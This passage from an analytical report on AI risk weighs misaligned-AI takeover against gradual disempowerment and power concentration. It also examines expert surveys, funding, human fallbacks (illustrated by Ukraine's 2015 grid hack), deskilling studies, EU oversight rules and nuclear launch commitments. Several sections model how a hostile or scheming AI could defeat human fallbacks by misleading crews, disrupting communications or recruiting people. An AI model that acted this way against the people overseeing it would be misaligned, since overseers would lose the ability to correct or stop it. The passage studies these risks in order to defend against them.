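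Another participant put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy, at around 40%. They put scheming at 20% and a direct takeover at about 10% after mitigation. The 40% combines two outcomes that Davidson separates, so although these figures appear to reverse his ranking, someone could accept both sets of numbers by assigning nearly all of the 40% to power concentration.

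### The case for putting misalignment first

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the loss of human jobs would by itself kill huge numbers of people or disempower everyone, though he thinks it could well concentrate power. He considers technical misalignment much more likely to disempower everyone, and also worries that war, terrorism or an accidental release of biological weapons could kill many. He therefore concentrates on misalignment. Because his argument is about the worst outcomes, it would be less useful to someone who thought permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction.

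Greenblatt also thinks most of the structural problem would disappear if everyone had an AI representative that was loyal to them, competitive with other people's, and available before they lost their influence. His proposals for wider access to strong models are partly meant to make this possible. If he is right, work on technical alignment also helps with structural risk, because nobody can have a loyal representative until developers know how to make one.

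Several respondents questioned whether representatives would be enough. One asked what would happen if each citizen had a single modest model while the government ran tens of thousands of better ones. Another asked what a representative could do for a worker whose labour nobody needs, since good advice does not create bargaining power. Representatives could still help, but these objections suggest that people would need that help while they still have votes, savings and jobs to bargain with, and that access would have to be roughly equal. Markets may not provide equal access without laws or subsidies.

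A further reply defended work on conditions rather than on particular routes to disaster. It argued that the interests of powerful institutions and ordinary people have overlapped unusually well for about 200 years, and that this overlap is worth protecting even if nobody can describe exactly how losing it would lead to catastrophe. In the 1950s, people who cared about human welfare had good reason to defend liberal democracy without forecasting in detail what would follow if it failed. The point is reasonable, but it makes structural work hard to compare with alternatives, because almost any reform could be described as "protecting the overlap", whereas a funder can ask how far a monitoring tool reduces successful takeovers.

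### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, makes a different objection to gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that they depict people as onlookers. The accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues focus on feedback that makes things worse. They say little about how harm can provoke opposition that slows the change.

Past technologies often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people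 whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

He also expects different countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger labour protection and welfare systems, China's government exercises tighter control over companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Disempowerment might therefore advance in one region and stall in another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting transformative AI, and it could come before the technology does.

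If this is right, d₁ should be lower than a smooth extrapolation of current trends suggests. But the case is incomplete. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived, and the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues expect could make future resistance easier to suppress. Resistance could also increase other risks. A government facing serious unrest might hurry to automate its security forces, or a conflict between blocs might weaken controls on dangerous systems. Jedlička does establish that forecasts should include public opposition, and that structural work can affect whether it leads to reform or violence.

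### Whether structural work can wait

Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later because the problem develops slowly. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be working against any response. A slower problem gives people time to understand it, and by then they could have powerful AI to help them. In the extreme case where everybody is losing power, they all have a strong reason to stop it.

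This argument about timing is serious and could hold even for someone who thinks d₁ is high. A questioner in another discussion made a related point by asking whether a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of around 2020 could have prevented them with a middling reputation and $100 million a year. Society as a whole struggled to respond even when the problems were visible, so a small group acting 30 years earlier might have achieved little.

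Waiting is better if later work would be effective enough to make up for the chance that it comes too late. If there is an even chance that a reform will still be possible in five years, work on it then has to achieve more than twice as much as work now for the same money. Whether that is plausible depends on how much warning people get, how much they can still undo, and who has the power to act.

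People would need to recognise the problem early and agree on what they were seeing, and slow change does not guarantee that they will. Christiano described a decline in which people might never reach agreement. In Davidson's own strongest scenario, most people dismiss accurate warnings as political attacks. One participant in the debate argued that climate change shows even a strong scientific consensus can fail to produce enough action, though others thought that comparison too gloomy.

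Forecasts of how long the warning period might last are weak. In a simulation in *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expects the analysis to be wrong in particular ways, so the date deserves little weight. But the argument for waiting also requires an estimate of the time available, and Davidson gives none beyond expecting the process to take years.

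Early choices would need to stay practical to reverse. Jedlička's survey of past technologies gives reasons to doubt that they would. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks by passing the Gauge Act, and the standard shaped later building. Such choices get locked in by sunk costs, habits and the need to match what others use, even when a better option exists. Early decisions about AI models, data and rules could be locked in the same way. By contrast, a government could probably raise or lower a tax on AI profits at short notice, as long as it could still enforce the tax.

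People who want to reverse the change would need the political power to do it. Davidson stresses how strong their incentive would be, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, they would be losing power at the same time, so those with the most reason to act may be the least able to.

This last condition is especially important if power collects in a few hands, which Davidson considers more likely than everyone losing it. The last influential people would then gain from letting the process continue, whereas they would share the public's interest in stopping it if they were losing power too. Davidson treats coups as urgent, but he also describes a slower path to the same result, in which owners and officials let markets concentrate power without plotting anything. Waiting seems most dangerous on that path, because gradual change makes it easy to postpone action and the people best able to reverse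 it would not want to.

The claim that structural work can wait is therefore too broad. It is stronger for measures that a functioning government could introduce quickly, such as income support, and for research that better AI will make much easier. Delay is riskier for measures that protect capacities people still have, including independent courts and elections, the skills to run essential services, and the legal authority to change what a government's AI does. A society that loses these capacities may need them in order to restore them.

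### How experts rank the risks

Surveys are another way to compare priorities, although few cover takeover and gradual disempowerment directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own area, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

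The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

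| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons the most severe risks, at 3.49 each on a five-point scale, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These differences are tiny and the intervals in the table overlap heavily, so the study gives little support to the claim that experts consider technical dangers clearly more severe than structural ones, or the reverse.

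The two scenarios differ more in their response to mitigation, which cuts the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half but the estimate for power centralisation by only about two fifths. Races between developers might therefore be easier to control than the concentration of power. One expert said concentration is hard to control because the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to collect its benefits. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies, and the study cannot show whether a larger fall reflects an easier problem.

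None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic but would leave humanity's future intact. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below those in the table. The table's figures also cover only five years, while gradual disempowerment might take decades. The categories overlap too. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so a funder cannot treat it as a measure of takeover risk.

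Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% named, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which is part of deep dependence, ranked 20th by severity but eighth on this list. Experts may worry about it for reasons that a five-year severity scale does not capture, or non-specialists may overrate it.

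### What AI safety leaders want to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, ran a smaller survey. They asked attendees directly whether each area should receive more or fewer resources than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

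Takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on them. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. That negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expect AI able to automate nearly all jobs to arrive after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI takeover. Respondents could also choose up to three specialisms that needed much more investment. Advocacy, policy and US–China relations ranked near the top, while technical AI safety came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it.

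The respondents were judging where *additional* effort would help, and several explained that they had favoured neglected areas. Their answers therefore don't show that they consider misaligned AI a small danger. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, though the question did not separate takeover from gradual loss. Concern about takeover can coexist with giving other risks high priority. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours names power-seeking AI takeover as its top-rated problem but also gives power concentration its highest level of priority.

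The survey is also a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The organisers invited people who already worry about existential risk, and a critic pointed out that widely read papers at the meeting had promoted work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Some respondents may have assumed that more money for one area meant less for another, while others may have voted to expand everything. The results are reasonable evidence that this community sees power concentration as neglected, but they only weakly indicate how much effort to shift towards it.

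### How money and staff are divided now

Spending figures do not show whether takeover or structural risk is neglected, because they do not divide the field that way. One compilation of public records lists about $764 million in itemised grants for AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Field-building, which includes fellowships, funds and large government programmes, accounts for $326 million, or over two fifths. Evaluations, which test what models can do, received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Governments have become major funders since 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it account for about $159 million.

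In the compilation, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, much faster than funding for the field as a whole. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. The closeness of the 2023 totals does not mean that funders nearly balanced takeover and structural risk, because "governance" includes both rules meant to stop a misaligned model from escaping and efforts to spread power more widely. A grant to an evaluation institute might help against takeover, misuse or both.

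The records also omit a lot of technical work. They show only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, although research on it has grown quickly. AI companies fund much of this research themselves, and their spending on staff and computing does not appear as grants. Including it would probably shift the total towards technical alignment, but these data don't show by how much.

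There is even less information on staff. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that far too few people work on power concentration and names only three groups that do so as a main activity: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. This is the impression of one participant, who is promoting EuroSafeAI, but it agrees with what the summit respondents wanted. Papers by summit attendees often described a shortage of skilled people, rather than money, as the main limit on AI safety work.

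A researcher sympathetic to concerns about gradual disempowerment conceded that the field has far fewer projects ready to start than research on misaligned AI, which is also underfunded. This shortage could limit how quickly a funder can shift the balance toward structural work. A large grant might be hard to spend at first, and could do more good by training people and turning broad worries into specific projects. The same researcher thought the two fields might need different skills. Alignment teams would seldom have hired the economists or constitutional lawyers who join structural work, so the two fields may compete more for money than for people.

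## Manual control of Ukraine's power grid and other human fallbacks

In the worked example, human fallback capacity made dependence on AI safer without making it less common. Ukraine's power grid had such capacity when it suddenly lost its automation on 23 December 2015. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, and staff restored it by hand within six hours. AI played no part in the attack or the recovery, and the control systems were ordinary industrial software.

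### How the power went off

Electricity distributors carry power from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses through substations, where circuit breakers connect or disconnect parts of the local grid. The three regional distributors that the hackers attacked had automated many of their breakers, so an operator could open and close them from a control room.

The hackers prepared for months, starting with deceptive emails sent as early as May 2014, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, an American programme on industrial cybersecurity. Once inside the office networks, they stole passwords and found the remote connection to the control systems. That connection seems to have required only a username and password. Each company used different control software, so the hackers had to learn three systems.

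Company staff told American investigators that the three attacks began within 30 minutes of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that operators watched cursors move across their screens as the intruders opened breakers. The intruders also changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. Opening breakers is a normal function of the software, so the intruders did not need a flaw in the breaker controls.

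The attackers then tried to prevent a quick recovery. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information, and SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reports that the attackers wiped workstations and servers. They also corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a working computer. At one company they reprogrammed the backup power supply to fail as well, and they blocked a call centre with thousands of fake calls so that customers could not report outages. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 disconnected substations but thought the true number was higher, and CyOTE puts it at more than 50.

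### How staff restored it

Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, all customers had power again within three to six hours. Lee and Conway, who helped write the joint study, say in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies went without the automation for almost a year.

Lee and Conway think people often mistake the quick restoration of power for a cyberdefence success. In their view, power came back largely because the operators still knew how to run the grid manually. The operators had done similar work after lightning strikes and equipment failures.

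The fallback depended on equipment and staff as well as knowledge. E&E News reported in 2016 that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. The companies also had enough staff nearby to reach dozens of sites in an afternoon. If any one of the three had been missing, the other two would have been of little use, so a company that keeps its manual switches but dismisses the people who can operate them has little to fall back on.

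Conditions outside the companies determined how well the fallback had to work. The day was unusually mild for December, many customers were used to power cuts, and hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators. A six-hour outage in severe cold, in a city without backup generators, could have killed people.

SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation might be unable to manually restore large parts of their systems. The Ukrainian companies had automated enough for attackers to cut customers' power remotely, but they could still operate manually. Further automation could have made the same attack much harder to reverse.

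Unlike many institutions, the grid could also keep working without its control computers, because breakers stay in their last position. The hackers had to open them to cut the power, and once crews had closed them again, electricity flowed without anyone making further decisions. A bank whose AI assesses every loan would stop lending if the AI failed. Its staff would have to take over a continuous stream of decisions, which would require many more people than resetting a few dozen switches.

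### Why fallbacks matter for both risks

Like the hospital with paper records, the Ukrainian companies could manage without a system they no longer trusted, and they operated manually for months. ICS-CERT advised other companies to rehearse plans for safely running or shutting down their processes in case the control system was actively working against them. The advice concerned human intruders, but such plans would also be useful against a misaligned AI. A fallback might even delay a takeover attempt by Christiano's influence-seeking systems, because it postpones the point at which society could no longer recover from their failure.

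Fallbacks help against structural risk by letting an institution take back a task and by keeping some people necessary. If only human crews can restore power, a government has a reason to keep those crews on its side. This preserves a little of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

This second benefit is easy to overestimate, because staff needed only in an emergency have less bargaining power than staff needed every day. If emergency staff went on strike on an ordinary day, their employer would lose almost nothing. A few hundred specialists might keep a national grid recoverable while everyone else lost influence. Yao (2026) similarly argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that a community can preserve a few experts and still leave most people with no practical way to challenge decisions that affect them. Yao also argues that refusing to use AI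 protects people only if they can do something after refusing. A right to opt out is of little use if people who exercise it face long delays or worse service.

A standby crew mainly lowers v₁, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds in a dependent society. Lowering d₁ probably requires many people to keep doing work that matters. In the worked example, halving v₁ alone removed about a third as much risk as halving both v₁ and d₁.

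Fallbacks could also increase dependence, because institutions may delegate more when they believe they can take the work back. If the fallback halves only v₁, a rise in the chance of deep dependence from 50% to about 63% cancels the benefit. If it halves both v₁ and d₁, no rise can cancel the benefit, because total risk would be 15.4% even if deep dependence were certain, compared with 17.8% at the start.

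### Evidence that unused skills decline

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this rate when doctors used to AI work without it.

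In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

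The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be small or very large. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

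The study cannot show that AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences would have opposite effects on the detection rate, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The detection rates were also below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors elsewhere.

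It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or attention. Three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. The decline might instead reflect attention, since doctors who expect software to mark growths may search less actively. Zhou mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking them. The Polish researchers also suspect reduced motivation and focus, according to Scientific American. The distinction matters for anyone planning a fallback, because attention might return within days once the AI was gone, while lost skill could take months of retraining. The Polish study ended too early to show which the doctors had lost.

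Hospitals still have good reason to use the software. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Patients benefit as long as the system works, but a hospital that judged it by daily results would not notice that its doctors were getting worse at working without it until someone turned it off.

Studies from other fields collected in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) suggest that the way people use automation affects how well they keep their skills. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four practice sessions scored 17% lower than others in a later exam without it, but students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. Airline pilots largely kept their manual flying skills after years of using autopilots, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they were keeping track of the flight.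 A drill that tests only whether staff can operate the switches could therefore miss the skill that had declined most.

### A model of skill loss

Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how skill and delegation affect each other. It describes human skill, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

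The first part is learning, which depends on a learning rate, α, on how much work people still do themselves, 1 − D, and on their existing skill. Skill matters because people with some ability learn from practice faster than people with none. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

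In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate. Delegation reduces people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate still more.

In simulations of 100 people, the loop made little difference until AI became nearly as good as a fully skilled person. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this collapse the "enrichment paradox", after an effect in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

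In this model, people lose more skill when the AI is more reliable, because failures force them to practise. With K at 0.90, average skill settled at 0.13 when the AI never failed and at 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Ukraine's grid may be a real example of this effect, since frequent faults had kept its crews in practice. A more reliable grid would have served customers better on most days but might have left the crews less prepared for the attack.

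Recovery is slow because people with little skill learn slowly. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their results support a weaker claim, that recovery in the model is slow but not practically impossible if people stop delegating. When they cut ε from 0.25 to 0.01, a factor of 25, recovery took only 2.8 times as long, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The harder problem is getting people to stop delegating while the AI is still available and better than they are.

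The threshold is also less certain than the loss of skill. Park and colleagues say that existing data support their estimates of how fast skills fade, but not the existence of a sudden collapse, which they call a hypothesis. They estimated the rate of forgetting in colonoscopy from the Polish study alone and treated the whole fall in detection as lost skill, so that study's weaknesses also affect their estimate. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and many other things changed in schools over those years.

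The model assumes that AI's ability stays fixed and that new workers start with the average skill of existing workers. It also treats skill as a single quantity, although an extended version has two skills. In that version, people who rely on AI for one skill can use the time saved to improve the other, but this benefit disappears once AI becomes good at both.

Park and colleagues measured K by dividing AI scores on professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They treat these scores as upper limits because tests tend to overstate AI's ability. If the threshold were real and the scores reflected performance at work, many professions would already be heading for a steep loss of skill. Measuring how well professionals perform without AI each year would show whether the model is right, and the data would be useful even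 if the model is wrong.

### Keeping people in practice

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes several remedies as part of a wider scheme for assigning work to people and AI systems. The simplest is to give people some tasks that AI would do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. Another is to require experts who review AI output to write out their reasons, or to describe in advance how a decision might go wrong, which makes it harder to approve something without thinking.

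Junior staff face a different problem, because beginners usually learn from simple, repetitive tasks, which are also the easiest to automate. A profession could therefore keep its current experts in practice and still have nobody to replace them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest software that tracks what each trainee can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. AI would help at first, for instance by supplying a template, and provide less help as the trainee improved.

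Nobody has tested these proposals together. Tomašev and colleagues describe the deliberate inefficiencies as minor and occasional, but the model by Park and colleagues suggests that small amounts of practice may not be enough. The following results are for K = 0.90.

| Share of work done without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

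One day a week without AI preserves 92% more skill than no requirement, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Only the 40% requirement, two days in every five, keeps skill above 0.5, the level they regard as resilient. Skills that fade slowly would need less practice, so the right amount could differ greatly between a power engineer and a radiologist.

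Practice also has to resemble the emergency. Routine manual work would not have prepared the Ukrainian crews for an opponent who was trying to undo their repairs. E-ISAC and SANS recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly and separate control systems from other networks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run more demanding exercises on Plum Island, near New York. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* describes five drills in three years, in which utility staff and security experts tried to restart a grid while hackers tried to keep it down. An equivalent drill would disconnect a hospital's or bank's AI systems without warning and measure how much service continued.

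### Authority without ability

Laws on human oversight mostly concern what people are entitled to do. The leading example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components in the electricity supply. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to halt it safely, for instance with a stop button. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

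These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers need to understand an AI system as well as be able to stop it. But the article does not require an organisation to keep its service running after someone presses the stop button. In Ukraine, the operators still had the authority to run the grid, but they could not use it once the hackers had changed the passwords. They had to rely on other staff who could do the job another way. Similarly, an overseer may be unable to justify stopping an AI system if the hospital cannot treat patients without it.

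Overseers may also fail to notice when they should intervene. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped considerably but did not remove the problem, and skill loss would gradually take away that protection.

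Tomašev and colleagues recommend deliberately making oversight take more effort when a system is uncertain or the stakes are high. The system could run routine tasks without interruption but require a written justification or manual action in those cases. Too many requests would weaken oversight, because people who face constant alarms start approving requests automatically. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against keeping a person in the process merely to take the blame for decisions they cannot really control.

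*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), which proposes an untested framework for teams of people and AI, argues that rules on oversight rarely specify who should review the output, by what criteria, or how much time to allow. These details determine whether Article 14 will preserve overseers' ability to oversee AI or only their authority to do so. A regulator could check this ability directly by giving overseers a few outputs with known errors and recording how many they catch. The same test would suit researchers who check AI's scientific work.

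### Cost, competition and stronger adversaries

Fallbacks are expensive and usually appear to achieve nothing. After the Ukrainian attack, some American experts wanted utilities to keep more staff and simple, non-programmable controls at the most important points of the grid. In an interview with E&E News, the security specialist Cris Thomas called this "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure software. Marty Edwards, who then led ICS-CERT, thought manual operation was easier for a company serving one small region than for one spread across several states.

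The cost of a manual fallback depends largely on how much of the service it has to preserve. The Ukrainian crews restored basic supply, not efficient operation. American utilities have a similarly limited aim in their "Supplemental Operating Strategies", nicknamed the MacGyver Project, which are plans for running the grid without its digital systems. As Kauffman describes in *The 'MacGyver Project'*, one part of this is keeping the mechanical handles that let a worker open or close a circuit at a substation. Keeping an existing handle is much cheaper than rebuilding manual control after removing it, so it makes sense to decide what to keep before automating further.

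Competition is a more serious obstacle than cost alone. A company that pays for idle staff and days without AI will charge more than a rival that does not, and its customers will see no difference until something goes wrong. Bara adds that oversight becomes harder to justify as AI improves, even though the consequences of neglecting it grow. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that rules must set a minimum level of checking that nobody can skip to save money, and the same reasoning applies to fallbacks. Preserving oversight in competitive markets therefore depends on structural governance.

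Fallbacks are easier to maintain in electricity distribution, because a local distributor usually has no direct competitor and a regulator can let it recover the cost from customers. But Lee and Conway report that many small American utilities cannot spend money on cybersecurity without a state regulator's approval, and that people disagree about whether local customers should pay for national security. Banks, software companies and armies would find fallbacks harder to maintain, because their rivals may be in countries with different rules.

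The last objection is that manual operation may not stop a far more capable adversary. Human hackers have already improved on the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. According to Lee and Conway, that attack took about 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work, whereas the malware that hit the grid a year later could do the equivalent in 45 seconds, and could work at any transmission substation in the world with the same equipment. Such attacks are becoming easier to repeat elsewhere as industrial systems become more standardised.

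A hostile AI could attack hundreds of distributors at once, leaving too few crews to visit every site. It could also disrupt the phones, fuel supplies and maps that crews depend on, or mislead them about which lines were safe. Software cannot turn a purely mechanical switch, but an AI might be able to do so by controlling robots or persuading people to help. Some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, could take effect too quickly for any fallback to help, which is a reason not to delegate them to AI at all.

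Fallbacks are therefore a poor last defence against an AI that can outthink and outnumber the people resisting it. They are more useful against limited failures, such as a misaligned system that controls one company's network and has not prepared for people to work around it. They also give people more reason to act early, because switching off a suspect system is less disruptive when its work can continue. This benefit shrinks as AI becomes more capable, so fallbacks cannot replace technical alignment.

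The value of human fallbacks against structural risk depends much less on defeating an opponent. A hospital that wants to take back a task from an obedient AI needs trained staff, working equipment and enough money, but it does not have to outwit anyone. Someone who expects a hostile AI to overcome any human defence could therefore still fund fallbacks, but would put less money into emergency crews and more into keeping large numbers of people in skilled work.

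## Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas crews in Ukraine could close the circuit breakers that hackers had opened. Launching nuclear weapons is therefore the clearest case of a decision that people should not hand over to AI, and rival governments have come closer to agreeing on it than on any other. Several have promised to keep people in control of the decision. Their promises cover much less of the work that AI might do beforehand, such as detecting an attack or advising the leader who has to respond.

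### What governments have promised

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. The newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The statement is not a treaty, and its American text does not define human control. The statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI identify incoming missiles and recommend a response without contradicting it, as long as a person made the final choice.

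The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed a month after the meeting, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties, and it does not limit what information AI may be used to give the president before the decision.

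An earlier promise, made by the United States, France and Britain in August 2022, goes further. It commits them to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include early warning and advice. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and "involvement" might mean only that an officer watches a screen. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that there are no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement the principle.

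In 2025, Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that track threats, help leaders plan and decide, and carry their orders to the forces. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

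No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons several of them gave. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution left out risks outside command systems and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose. These votes do not show that any government wants machines to launch weapons. The resolution takes note of the American and Chinese statement and of the French and British commitment.

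At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, and explicitly mentioned early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

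| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, France and Britain, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US and China, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes the president decides | Covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Covered if part of the command system | Covered | Covered |

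### What makes a delegation irreversible

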